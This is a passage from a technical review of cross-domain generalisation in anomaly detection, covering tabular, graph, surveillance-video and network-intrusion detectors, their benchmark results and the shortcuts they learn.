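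Both results suggest that OFA-TAD learned a rule for spotting outliers from a list of distances, not what makes a payment fraudulent or a patient ill. The rule fails when the labelled anomalies are not outliers. On three tables, about speech, yeast proteins and breast cancer, OFA-TAD's AUROC was between 46% and 49%, and nearest neighbours also scored below 50% on all three.

### Training on artificial tables

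Another approach avoids the shortage of labelled tables by generating them. *FoMo-0D* (2024) introduced a detector trained only on artificial tables, and *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended it with a larger model, OutFormer. OutFormer takes normal rows from a new table together with the rows to be judged, and gives each row being judged an outlier score without training on that table.

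OutFormer's training data contain five types of outlier. Some have extreme values, like a recorded body weight of 700 kg. Others break a relationship between columns, like a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg, though each value is possible on its own.

To test whether training on one type of outlier prepares a model for others, Ding and colleagues trained the earlier FoMo-0D architecture on one type at a time. The model trained on one kind of broken relationship had an AUROC of 99.4% on new tables with the same kind of outlier, but only 75% to 81% on the other four types. Nearest neighbours, a distance score that needs no training, did better on all four (86% to 98%). The model that transferred best had trained on tables made of several bell-shaped clusters, with outliers that spread too widely in some columns. On the other four types, its results were within about one point of nearest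 neighbours.

More varied training tables did not automatically help either. Adding the other types of table to the clusters lowered the AUROC on ADBench's real tables from 92.0% to 89.8%, because the new types dominated the training. A schedule that kept choosing tables of suitable difficulty raised it to 92.6%. Across more than 1,500 real tables, OutFormer with this schedule matched nearest neighbours on AUROC and was significantly better than every competing method on AUPR.

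### New types of anomaly in a familiar table

A detector may also have to generalise within one table, from the anomalies that staff have labelled to types they haven't seen. Weakly supervised detectors are designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled rows. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared these detectors with general-purpose models in a benchmark of 36 algorithms and 61 datasets.

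The general-purpose models included TabPFN and LimiX, two tabular foundation models that weren't designed for anomaly detection. They classify rows in a new table from labelled examples that the user supplies. Yao and colleagues marked the known anomalies as one class and all unlabelled rows as the other. With five labelled anomalies per table, LimiX had an average AUPR of 64.1%, compared with 57.8% for PReNet, a specialised detector. The specialised detectors remained competitive only when there was a single labelled anomaly.

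Yao and colleagues also sorted the types of anomaly in each table by their distance from the normal data, trained the detectors on the distant types, and tested them on a mixture of these and closer types they had not seen. Specialised detectors such as DevNet and PReNet did best when the test contained no new types, but their results dropped sharply as the share of new types rose. At moderate shares, they did worse than the tabular foundation models and methods based on decision trees.

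A map of the scores on one dataset, features of metal nuts, shows how this happens. DevNet gave high scores in narrow regions around the known anomalies and near-zero scores to new types, even nearby ones. LimiX drew a compact boundary that included both the known and new anomalies. Yao and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors memorise particular anomalies. The map is a single example, but the drop in performance also fits this explanation.

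LimiX's advantage is evidence that the general skill of drawing a sensible boundary from a few examples transfers, but it doesn't show a universal notion of abnormality, because the examples came from the same table. The advantage shrank as the number of columns grew, which makes these models less attractive for the long feature vectors that image and text encoders produce. Yao and colleagues list a foundation model that captures "universal abnormal patterns across domains" as a direction for future work.

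### Comparing a node with its neighbours

Graphs have the same problem as tables, because their nodes have different attributes in different domains. A graph consists of nodes and links, such as bank accounts and the payments between them, and an anomaly is often a node, such as a fraudster's account. *A Survey of Generalization of Graph Anomaly Detection* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transfer learning, which assumes that the old and new graphs share attributes and types of anomaly, from foundation models, which are meant to work on graphs from any domain.

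Links provide a ready-made reference, since each node can be compared with its neighbours. Qiao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyGFM*, use this to build a detector in four steps:

1. SVD reduces the attributes of every graph to the same number of columns.
2. A graph neural network computes features hᵢ for each node i.
3. The detector subtracts the average features of the node's neighbours: rᵢ = hᵢ − mean of hⱼ over the neighbours j. This is a residual, like those that image detectors compute from normal references.
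4. It compares the residual with two learned vectors, or prototypes, pₙ for "normal" and pₐ for "abnormal".

In training, the prototypes move as close as possible to the residuals of labelled normal and abnormal nodes. The score of a new node is

s = exp(rᵢ · pₐ) + β · exp(−rᵢ · pₙ),

where β sets the weight of the second term. The two vectors stay fixed when the detector moves to a new graph, like the vectors n and a in UniADet, but they describe differences from neighbours instead of the nodes themselves.

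Qiao and colleagues trained AnomalyGFM on one Facebook graph with 1,081 nodes, 25 of them anomalous. They tested it on nine other graphs, including graphs of reviews, Bitcoin transactions and online discussions. Its average AUROC was 65.4%, compared with 58.5% for the best competing method, UNPrompt. Its average AUPR was 23.5%, nearly double UNPrompt's 12.8%, but most of that lead came from two graphs of Amazon reviewers. On the other seven, AnomalyGFM averaged 12.2% and UNPrompt 10.7%, with chance at about 9%.

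The method assumes that normal nodes resemble their neighbours, which is not true of every graph. When Qiao and colleagues aligned the prototypes with the original features instead of the residuals, the average AUROC fell to 59.0%. But AUROC rose from 62.0% to 77.7% on the Bitcoin graph and from 56.1% to 66.7% on a graph of financial transactions. Linked nodes resemble each other least in these two test graphs, so neighbours are a poor standard of normality there.

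### Training that makes results worse

A detector may work on a new graph because of its design rather than its training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Alignment in Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection*, tested this by running four detectors, including AnomalyGFM and UNPrompt, with their initial, untrained weights and again after training on source graphs. Each detector showed negative transfer on most of the 14 test graphs, meaning it did worse after training, and for two of them performance also fell on average.

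They attribute this to methods such as SVD, which give graphs the same number of columns but not columns with the same meaning. The first column might reflect vocabulary in a graph of scientific papers and the number of reviews in a shopping graph. A network that has learned to flag high values in the first graph then applies a meaningless rule to the second. Nguyen et al. (2026), in *A Zero-shot Generalized Graph Anomaly Detection Framework via Node Reconstruction*, make a similar criticism of UNPrompt, which relies on attributes having consistent meanings. Training can also make a detector specific to one graph's normal data. According to *Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection via Prototype-Based Distillation* (2026), CoLA, a detector trained without labels, had an AUROC of 87.8% on the citation graph Cora when trained on that graph, but lost more than 24 points when it had to generalise across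 domains.

Liu and colleagues found that untrained detectors worked mainly because their designs compare nodes with neighbours. Removing the parts that do so lowered the results considerably. Their own detector, REFI-GAD, therefore replaces the attributes with a "relational fingerprint" of five numbers per node:

- the average distance between its features and those of its neighbours
- the average cosine similarity with its neighbours
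- the cosine similarity with the average of the whole graph
- its number of links
- the share of possible links among its neighbours that actually exist.

The method converts each number to its rank within the graph, so that "more links than 95% of nodes" means the same in a small graph as in a large one. A transformer takes the fingerprints as input and compares each node with labelled examples from the new graph, by default 50 normal and 50 anomalous.

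In the strictest test, Liu and colleagues trained on three domains (social networks, online shopping and interaction records) and tested on a fourth, citation graphs. The table gives the mean AUROC over five citation graphs.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| AnomalyGFM | 39.5% |
| UNPrompt | 70.1% |
| ARC | 85.4% |
| IA-GGAD | 90.6% |
| REFI-GAD | 95.3% |

REFI-GAD scored 4.76 points higher than IA-GGAD, the best of the earlier detectors. AnomalyGFM did worse than guessing, so its prototypes tended to score normal nodes on these graphs as more abnormal than anomalous ones. Training on the three source domains usually made the earlier detectors worse on citation graphs, but it improved REFI-GAD by 4.15 points on average. Without that training, REFI-GAD would have scored about 91%, slightly above IA-GGAD. Most of its performance therefore comes from the fingerprints and the labelled examples,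 with a modest gain from the source domains.

Testing on citation graphs probably inflates the scores of all the better detectors. Researchers usually plant the anomalies in these graphs by linking random papers into dense groups or by giving a paper the attributes of a very different one, and the fingerprint measures both kinds of change almost directly. In their main test, Liu and colleagues trained REFI-GAD on seven graphs and tested it on seven others. Its AUROC was only 60.3% on Questions and 62.1% on Reddit, two graphs of online communities.

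The need for labelled anomalies is a more basic limitation. The Facebook graph that Qiao and colleagues used has only 25 anomalies, half the number that REFI-GAD expects as examples. The labels matter because the same fingerprint can mean different things. A spammer may stand out by having far more links than other accounts, while another kind of outlier has hardly any. *Towards Generalist Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in detecting abnormal whole graphs. Dense links can reveal a group of fraudsters in a social network, whereas a molecule may be toxic because of one small group of atoms.

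## Testing video detectors on other datasets

Like pedestrians on the road, cyclists on a walkway are labelled abnormal in one video dataset and normal in another. They are anomalies in ShanghaiTech, which consists of campus surveillance footage, but normal in XD-Violence, which mixes violent and ordinary scenes from films, news, sport and surveillance cameras.

Most of the detectors in this section learn from videos labelled only as "normal" or "abnormal", because marking the exact seconds of every fight or accident takes a lot of work. The detector cuts each video into short snippets and scores each one. Training raises only the highest snippet scores in abnormal videos and lowers only the highest in normal videos. This method, called multiple instance learning, assumes that an abnormal video contains at least one abnormal snippet. Researchers usually report AUROC over all frames of the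 test videos.

### Six datasets with six definitions

Cho and colleagues measured how well such detectors transfer between six datasets. UCF-Crime and XD-Violence mainly show crime and violence, UBI-Fights shows fights, TAD shows traffic and ShanghaiTech shows campus walkways. LAD covers 14 kinds of event, from crashes to people falling into water. The training sets range from 238 to 3,954 videos, so they brought each one to 386 by cutting the larger sets and adding footage from two similar datasets to TAD and ShanghaiTech. They trained one detector per dataset and tested it on all six.

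| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another (mean of five) | Range of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 77.9% | 61.4% | 50.5–74.1% |
| XD-Violence | 83.2% | 63.1% | 45.1–71.4% |
| LAD | 83.8% | 66.8% | 58.7–74.2% |
| UBI-Fights | 92.6% | 66.2% | 56.6–71.1% |
| TAD | 90.8% | 61.9% | 41.6–68.5% |
| ShanghaiTech | 90.8% | 49.2% | 41.9–56.5% |
| *Mean* | *86.5%* | *61.4%* | |

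In five of the 30 transfers, AUROC fell below 50%. In one of them, a detector trained on ShanghaiTech, where a car on the walkway is an anomaly, scored 41.6% on TAD's road videos.

Cho and colleagues call an event an "abnormal conflict" if it is labeled abnormal in some datasets and normal in others. Besides pedestrians on the road, their examples include cyclists, runners and cars on walkways. All of these are labeled abnormal in ShanghaiTech, along with skateboards and jumping. ShanghaiTech shares few categories with the other datasets.

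The datasets also look different, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop comes from conflicting definitions. When detectors were trained on the full training sets and tested on UCF-Crime, AUROC rose from 50.8% for TAD through ShanghaiTech, LAD and XD-Violence to 74.8% for UBI-Fights. Cho and colleagues attribute this order to the number of conflicting categories. However, they also measured the distance in feature space between each dataset's normal scenes and those of UCF-Crime. That distance falls in the same order, from 9.8 for TAD to 5.9 for UBI-Fights, so either cause could explain the ranking.

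People disagree about what is abnormal even within one dataset. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, compared four independent annotations of the abnormal test videos in each of three datasets. Agreement on which frames were abnormal, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.51 for UCF-Crime, 0.64 for MSAD and 0.68 for XD-Violence. Annotators mostly agreed on when an event began but not on when it ended. In UCF-Crime, the new annotators judged at least 30% of the videos labelled as stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be normal. A shop assistant taking a T-shirt looks much like a thief to a viewer who doesn't know who works there.

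### A separate output for each dataset

Cho and colleagues address this by sharing most of the network between the datasets. The shared layers turn a snippet into features z, and each dataset has its own output head, a small final layer that turns z into a score. A training video from one dataset doesn't adjust the other datasets' heads. A pedestrian on the road can therefore score low on the UCF-Crime head and high on the TAD head.

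In one version, each head consists of two vectors, n_d for "normal" and a_d for "abnormal" in dataset d. The score is

cos(a_d, z) + 1 − cos(n_d, z).

This is close to Gao and Wang's detector for factory defects, except that it has a pair of vectors for each dataset instead of one pair for all datasets.

Cho and colleagues also train an auxiliary classifier to predict abnormal conflicts from the shared features. A snippet counts as a conflict if the highest and lowest scores from the six heads differ by more than a threshold. The classifier influences the features during training, and they remove it for testing.

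The next table gives the mean AUROC over the six datasets. The first column of results is for the detector trained on all six, and the second is for the detector trained on five and tested on the sixth.

| Design | All six in training | Test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| One head for all datasets | 85.6% | 70.4% |
| One head, with conflict classifier | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| One head per dataset | 86.8% | 59.0% |
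| One head per dataset, with conflict classifier | 86.9% | 66.1% |
| Two vectors per dataset | 86.1% | 72.1% |
| Two vectors per dataset, with conflict classifier | 86.3% | 76.0% |

A single network with six heads, trained on all six datasets, did as well as six separate detectors, which averaged 86.5%. A network with one head scored only about a point lower, probably because the datasets look different enough for one head to apply the right rule based on the scene. The gap was larger on UBI-Fights, where one head reached 85.8% and separate heads reached 93.1%.

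Separate heads work only if someone tells the detector which definition of abnormality applies. Liu and colleagues use the formula y = F(v, z), where z is the definition. In Cho and colleagues' detector, the dataset's name serves as z and has six possible values. Cho and colleagues thus concede that a single score cannot be right for all six datasets. Their detector shares features across domains but keeps a separate definition of abnormality for each dataset. It has no head for a new camera that matches none of the six.

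### Leaving one dataset out

For a dataset left out of training, the simple version with one head per dataset uses the highest score from any head. An event labeled abnormal in only one training dataset is therefore flagged in any left-out dataset, which may be why this version averaged 59.0%, compared with 61.4% for detectors trained on a single other dataset. The version with two vectors does better because it compares each snippet with both the closest "abnormal" vector and the closest "normal" one.

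The plain single head with the conflict classifier had the best result, 76.6%, which is some evidence against the idea that separate heads learn something general about abnormality. A single head has no other heads to disagree with, so Cho and colleagues counted snippets with scores between 0.4 and 0.7 as conflicts. The detector is unsure about these snippets, but not necessarily because definitions conflict, so the six-point gain may come from treating uncertain snippets differently.

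The rise from 61.4% to 76.6% closes about three fifths of the gap to detectors trained on the test dataset. Most of the rise seems to come from the training data, since four existing detectors trained on the same five datasets, without the new heads or classifier, averaged between 71.8% and 74.9%. Training on five datasets also means five times as many videos, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from more footage and how much from more varied footage.

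ShanghaiTech remained the hardest dataset, with an AUROC of 60.4% for the version with two vectors and the classifier. When Cho and colleagues gave this version about 20 labelled videos from each test dataset, its AUROC rose to 76.2% on ShanghaiTech, while the average over all six datasets rose only from 76.0% to 79.8%. A few examples helped most where the dataset's definition of an anomaly was most unusual. When the test dataset's whole training set was available, training first on the other five datasets added less than a point (87.2% against 86.5%).

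Training on more datasets can also worsen performance. UBnormal consists of animated scenes in which people fall, crawl or drive outside their lane, and its test videos contain types of anomaly that its training videos lack. A detector trained on UBnormal alone reached an AUROC of 75.1%. Adding the other six datasets lowered this to 68.0% with a single head, a case of negative transfer. Using separate vectors for each dataset, with the conflict classifier, raised it to 74.5%.

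### Normal footage from another camera

Many surveillance systems have no labelled anomalies and learn only from normal footage. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tests how well detectors work when that footage comes from a different place than the one they monitor. It uses four datasets. Ped1 and Ped2 show pedestrian walkways where bicycles and carts are anomalies, Avenue shows a campus scene with people running and throwing things, and the fourth is ShanghaiTech. A frozen encoder turns each frame into one vector, and the anomaly score is one minus the average cosine similarity to the five closest normal frames, a variant of the nearest-neighbour score.

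Rashidi built a memory of normal frames from each of four datasets and tested each memory on all four, using four different encoders. This gives 64 combinations of encoder, training data and test data, 48 of which cross from one dataset to another. The audit also converts the results into false alarms per hour, assuming 10 frames a second and a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the anomalous frames.

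| Encoder | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other datasets | False alarms per hour, same | False alarms per hour, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.6% | 49.5% | 25,568 | 32,169 |
| DINOv2 | 72.5% | 49.0% | 26,491 | 33,004 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.6% | 51.1% | 28,072 | 32,568 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69.8% | 50.1% | 26,553 | 32,075 |
| *All four* | *70.4%* | *49.9%* | *26,406* | *32,456* |

On other datasets, the detector's average is no better than random guessing. An hour contains 36,000 frames at this frame rate, so 32,456 false alarms per hour means that the detector flags 90% of normal frames to catch 90% of anomalous ones, the same result as flagging 90% of all frames at random. Even on its own dataset, the detector flags 73% of normal frames at this threshold.

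Any practical system would merge consecutive flagged frames into one event, so an operator would see fewer than 32,000 separate alarms. But a detector that stays in alarm for most of the day is useless even if it logs only a few long events. A usable threshold has to be strict, because keeping false frame-level alarms to at most ten an hour requires a false-positive rate below 0.03%.

Scores for individual pairs of datasets vary widely around the averages. With CLIP features, a memory built from Ped2 scored 34.0% on ShanghaiTech, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With DINOv2 features, a memory built from ShanghaiTech scored 71.4% on Ped2, better than most detectors score on the dataset they were built from. ShanghaiTech covers 13 scenes, so its normal frames may include a scene similar to the Ped2 walkway. Rashidi's explanation for scores below 50% is that the new background makes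 the normal frames look more unusual than the anomalous ones.

Rashidi also concludes that the best encoder transfers worst, because DINOv2 has the highest AUROC within a dataset and the lowest on other datasets. The evidence for this is weak, since all four encoders are within about a point of 50% on other datasets and the larger drop for DINOv2 mostly reflects its higher starting AUROC. The broader finding that AUROC drops on other datasets is better supported. When Rashidi replaced the nearest-neighbour score with the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to the normal frames and repeated the test on three of the datasets, the drop was almost the same, 20.8 points instead of 20.2.

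The audit applies one camera's normal references to another camera, so it shows that normality does not transfer. This is a useful warning for anyone installing a detector calibrated elsewhere, but it was predictable, because new buildings, lighting and camera angles change the distance from the references much more than a bicycle does. Rashidi writes that DINOv2 "has learned the camera, not the concept of anomaly", but this detector has no training on anomalies, so no part of it had an opportunity to learn that concept.

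The audit therefore leaves out two more promising kinds of transfer. One uses an abnormality direction learned from labelled anomalies, and the other uses a short clip of normal footage from the new camera, which Rashidi suggests as future work. The same-dataset results show only what these encoders can do with a full set of references from the right camera, and that upper limit is low, at 70%. The encoders are small, and the DINOv2 model is the smallest in its family. They also compress a whole frame, reduced to 224 pixels, into one vector, which can miss a distant cyclist as easily as a small factory defect. The audit does not try patch features.

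### Newer detectors trained with labelled anomalies

A detector trained on labelled anomalies could learn something that transfers even when the background changes, but whether it does depends mostly on the pair of datasets. In *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Chen, Nan and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on ShanghaiTech and tested them on UCF-Crime, then did the reverse. The detectors had AUROCs between 81% and 98% on the dataset they were trained on, but between 38% and 56% on the other, with an average of about 50%. The paper's own detector, which weighs its evidence according to the scene and the action, transferred best, with about 56% in both directions. Newer designs barely reduced this drop in AUROC between the two datasets.

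UCF-Crime and XD-Violence are a much easier pair. Five of XD-Violence's six categories also appear in UCF-Crime, and the exception is riots. *RefineVAD* (2025) reports an average precision of 77.6% on XD-Violence for a detector trained on UCF-Crime, compared with 88.7% after training on XD-Violence itself. About 23% of the test frames are anomalous, so chance-level average precision is about 23%. The transferred detector's gain over chance is roughly five sixths of the gain from training on XD-Violence. This is good transfer to new footage, with nearly the same definition of abnormality in both datasets.

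Liu and colleagues made a wider comparison in the study that proposed written definitions of anomalies. They tested VadCLIP, which builds on CLIP features, after training on UCF-Crime, XD-Violence or PreVAD. PreVAD is their own collection of 35,279 videos, which cover violence, vehicle accidents, fires, robberies, animal attacks and accidents at home and at work. The last column of the table shows VadCLIP's results after training on the test dataset itself, where Chen and colleagues or the benchmark study by Liu, Li and colleagues report them. All figures are AUROCs.

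| Test dataset | Trained on UCF-Crime | Trained on XD-Violence | Trained on PreVAD | Trained on test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | – | 80.2% | 79.4% | 88.0% |
| MSAD (crime, traffic, mishaps) | 88.1% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| TAD (traffic cameras) | 74.5% | 83.6% | 86.0% | – |
| LAD (mixed) | 74.3% | 74.5% | 75.0% | – |
| UBnormal (animated) | 56.2% | 57.4% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| DoTA (accidents in driving videos) | 50.9% | 49.0% | 50.6% | – |

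The gap disappears on MSAD and is about eight points on UCF-Crime. On DoTA, the detector performs at chance level. VadCLIP performs poorly on UBnormal even after training on it, so its low scores there are weaker evidence of poor transfer.

The choice of detector also matters. After training on XD-Violence, VadCLIP scored 80.2% on UCF-Crime, while PEL, an older design, scored 54.5%. CLIP features alone do not explain the difference, since the only detector that used them in Chen and colleagues' cross-dataset test did no better than the rest.

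Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 7.6% from training on PreVAD instead of the much smaller XD-Violence, but the scores they list for these six test datasets give a gain of less than 1%. Their detector, which also receives a written definition, did better than VadCLIP on all seven test datasets. However, Song and Lee (2026) found in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* that a branch of the detector that never receives the definition does nearly as well.

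Jain, Dabouei and Xu (2024), in *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision*, made an earlier attempt to close the gap with unlabelled footage. They trained two models with different encoders on a labelled dataset, used them to label outside videos, and gave less weight in further training to snippets on which the models disagreed. They report average gains over earlier methods of 19.6 points on UCF-Crime and 12.9 points on XD-Violence in cross-dataset tests. This method can teach a detector about new scenes, but both models learn what counts as abnormal from the same labelled source, so they would give the same wrong label where that definition doesn't fit the new domain.

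### Recognising the video or finding the event

A high AUROC on another dataset can also mean less than it seems, because of the way researchers compute it. They pool the frames of all test videos and compare every abnormal frame with every normal one. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, split these comparisons into two groups:

AUROC = w · AUROC(within videos) + (1 − w) · AUROC(between videos),

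where w is the share of comparisons in which both frames come from the same video. On UCF-Crime, w is 0.39%, and on XD-Violence it is 0.07%. A detector that improved from guessing to perfection at finding the moment of the crime within each UCF-Crime video would gain at most 0.2 points of AUROC if its comparisons between videos stayed the same.

Song and Lee then trained classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score. These classifiers cannot locate an anomaly within a video, yet the best of them reached 97.2% on ShanghaiTech, 81.4% on UCF-Crime, 90.8% on XD-Violence and 89.8% on MSAD. In 120 runs of existing detectors, replacing each frame's score with the average for its video preserved a median of 98.8% of the AUROC above chance.

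VadCLIP may therefore reach 88% on MSAD by separating alarming videos from calm ones, which is easier than finding the event. That would help explain why it falls to 50% on DoTA, where every video contains an accident and recognising alarming videos doesn't help. The drop could also occur because footage from a moving car looks unlike most of the training data. Scoring whole videos is less effective on datasets like those in Rashidi's audit. On the version of ShanghaiTech with only normal training videos, a detector that gave each video a single score could reach at most 75.8%, compared with 98.4% on the version for detectors trained with labels.

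A detector may also learn to recognize places instead of abnormal events. In their study of benchmarks, Liu and colleagues split ShanghaiTech so that some scenes contributed only normal videos to the training set and others only abnormal ones. PEL then scored 94.6% on three new scenes. It scored 16.4% on the training scenes with the roles reversed, so that the normal videos came from places where it had seen only anomalies, because it had learned to associate particular walkways with anomalies. This split is a worst case because location perfectly predicts the label in training, but collections of web videos have a milder form of the same flaw. They may include a robbery in a shop but no normal footage of that shop.

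To test this on UCF-Crime, Liu and colleagues took still frames from abnormal training videos and used a video generator to produce 100 clips of ordinary behaviour in the same places. At a threshold of 0.5, PEL's false-positive rate was 0.5% on the original test videos and 56.2% on the generated ones. At 10 frames a second, that is 180 false alarms an hour compared with about 20,000. VadCLIP's rate rose from 2.4% to 44.2%. The rate for UR-DMU, another detector trained on video-level labels, rose from 1.1% to 18.0%, and the rate for a version trained on frame-level labels rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. Artefacts in the generated clips could account for some of these alarms, and a new camera would seldom show a place from the training set.

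## Testing intrusion detectors on other networks

An intrusion detector monitors a computer network for signs of attack, such as someone guessing passwords, a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a server, or malware contacting its operator. Normal activity differs from one network to the next, as it does between surveillance cameras. Attackers also try to avoid detection, which makes the anomalies harder to find.

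Data cross a network in packets, each with a payload, which is the content, and headers, which contain the delivery information. The headers include the IP addresses of the two machines and a port number for each, which identifies the program that sends or receives the data. For example, a web server usually receives encrypted connections on port 443. Packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and protocol form a flow, which roughly corresponds to one connection. Detectors often work on tables with one row per flow and columns for duration, bytes sent in each direction and similar measurements. Encryption hides much of the content, but according to *ProtoTab* (2026), an outside observer can still see general header fields and the order, direction and timing of the packets.

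Normal traffic differs between networks because it depends on what the people and machines on each network do. A transfer of 200 GB to another country every night may be a backup at one company and data theft at another. Normal traffic also changes when staff install new software or start working from home. Attackers can change their behaviour too, for example by copying files slowly over several weeks to avoid an alarm for large transfers.

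Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators rarely used machine learning to find attacks, although researchers had published a great many detectors that did so. Operators mostly relied on rules that describe known attacks. Sommer and Paxson argued that intrusion detection is fundamentally harder than the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, for several reasons:

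- Machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has seen, such as spam, than at finding something new. A detector trained on normal traffic has to assume that its training data cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title.
- Errors are expensive. A shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and one missed attack can do serious damage.
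- An unusual flow is not necessarily a harmful one, and an anomaly score doesn't explain the difference to the operator.
- Traffic varies enormously even within one network, so a stable picture of normality is hard to obtain.
- Real traffic contains private information, so researchers have few realistic public datasets on which to test their detectors.

In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to apply machine learning to a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to find out why a detector works, instead of only reporting that it does. Intrusion detection datasets have grown since then, but most still consist of attacks that researchers staged in a laboratory.

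### Near-perfect scores and what lies behind them

Two popular datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, provide a fairly easy test of transfer because they have the same columns and similar attacks, produced largely with the same tools. Their networks differ in layout, however. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) trained classifiers on each dataset, with its attacks labelled, and tested them on the other.

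Campos first repeated the usual test, which splits one dataset's flows at random into training and test sets. A random forest reached an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017. But a single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in each set. Campos therefore ran a stricter test that held out whole attack campaigns, or whole days where the data don't identify campaigns.

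The table gives the F1 for telling attacks from benign traffic under the stricter test and across datasets. XGBoost is another method based on decision trees. The within-dataset figures are the best of four settings. The last column is the F1 of a detector that flags every flow, calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset.

| Test data | Training data | Random forest | XGBoost | Flagging everything |
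|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | other campaigns from 2017 | 0.519 | 0.596 | 0.33 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.459 | 0.274 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | other campaigns from 2018 | 0.767 | 0.580 | 0.73 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.776 | 0.381 | 0.73 |

Most of the drop from 0.997 occurs before the detector is moved to another network. Once Campos held out whole campaigns, moving the random forest to the other network lowered its score by only 0.06 in one direction and not at all in the other. XGBoost's score fell much more, by 0.32 and 0.20. The comparison also slightly favors the cross-network results, because their training data include every campaign from the other dataset, some of them made with the same tools as the test attacks.

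The high share of attacks in the 2018 data inflates the 0.776. Attacks make up 58% of the flows because Campos removed most of the benign ones. The forest found 68% of the attacks with a precision of 90%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 11%. If only 1% of flows were attacks, the forest's precision would be about 6%, much as in the earlier example of rare anomalies.

Faulty data explain part of the poor performance. XGBoost's F1 under the strict test rose from 0.596 to 0.949 on a version of CIC-IDS2017 in which other researchers had corrected mistakes in how traffic is divided into flows and labeled. That version keeps only attacks that succeeded, which may also make detection easier.

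Transfer between less similar datasets is worse. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used UNSW-NB15, a general intrusion dataset, and TON_IoT, which contains traffic from connected devices. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset classified 95.1% of flows correctly for UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% for TON_IoT. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, using the seven columns they share, it classified only 38.1% and 39.5% correctly.

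These figures are worse than guessing. The published precision and recall imply that the forest trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 38% of the attacks in TON_IoT but about 62% of the benign flows. In the other direction, it flagged 53% of the attacks and about 84% of the benign flows. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the loss of columns contributed, but a detector that only lacked information would flag both kinds of flow about equally often. This one had learned patterns that were more common in benign flows than in attacks on the new network.

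Logistic regression trained on UNSW-NB15 had an accuracy of 77.8% on TON_IoT because it flagged almost every flow as an attack, and 78% of the flows were attacks.

### Learning the laboratory instead of the attack

Intrusion datasets contain many shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but have no real connection with what the label means. Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026) point out in *NetVAD* that the attacks in many datasets come from dedicated machines with fixed addresses. A model can then get a near-perfect score by memorising those addresses, but this won't help it detect an attacker with a different one. Timestamps can also be shortcuts if all the attacks took place on, say, a Wednesday afternoon.

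Addresses and timestamps are easy to delete, but other columns can also contain traces of the laboratory. Campos's classifiers were surprisingly good at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that hides malicious code in the text of a web page or form, even though the columns contained nothing from that text. Campos suspects that the classifiers were detecting features of the researchers' simulation, such as the attack's timing or the length of its flows.

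Ports are harder to handle because they carry some real information. Earlier research found that the destination port alone gave high accuracy on a widely used dataset. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) tried to remove this shortcut by replacing every port number with one of four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, or above 49151. Adding the protocol and four header flags gave 16 columns in total.

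They trained four models on the Edge-IIoTset dataset. Each was smaller than 8 KB so that it could run on industrial equipment. They then ran the models unchanged on data from two other networks. Gotham contains traffic from 104 connected devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 comes from an industrial control system in a laboratory. The last column is again calculated from the share of attacks.

| Test data | Share of attacks | F1, four models | F1, flagging everything |
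|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (training network) | about 50% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Gotham | 10.6% | 0.18–0.28 | 0.19 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14 |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, none of the models did better than flagging all traffic as attacks. The decision tree came closest by flagging almost everything. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 98% of the attacks and 99% of the benign traffic. Its F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.53 on a sample of the same data with a higher proportion of attacks, although its recall was the same and it was no better at distinguishing attacks from benign traffic.

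The broad port categories had become the new shortcut, accounting for 83% of the decision tree's feature importance. The tree's strongest sign of an attack was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

Some of the drop in performance on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 comes from how its data was recorded. Its rows describe whole flows, while those in the training data describe single packets, and it lacks the four header flags, which Hakim and colleagues filled with zeros. Gotham doesn't have these problems, but the results on it were still poor.

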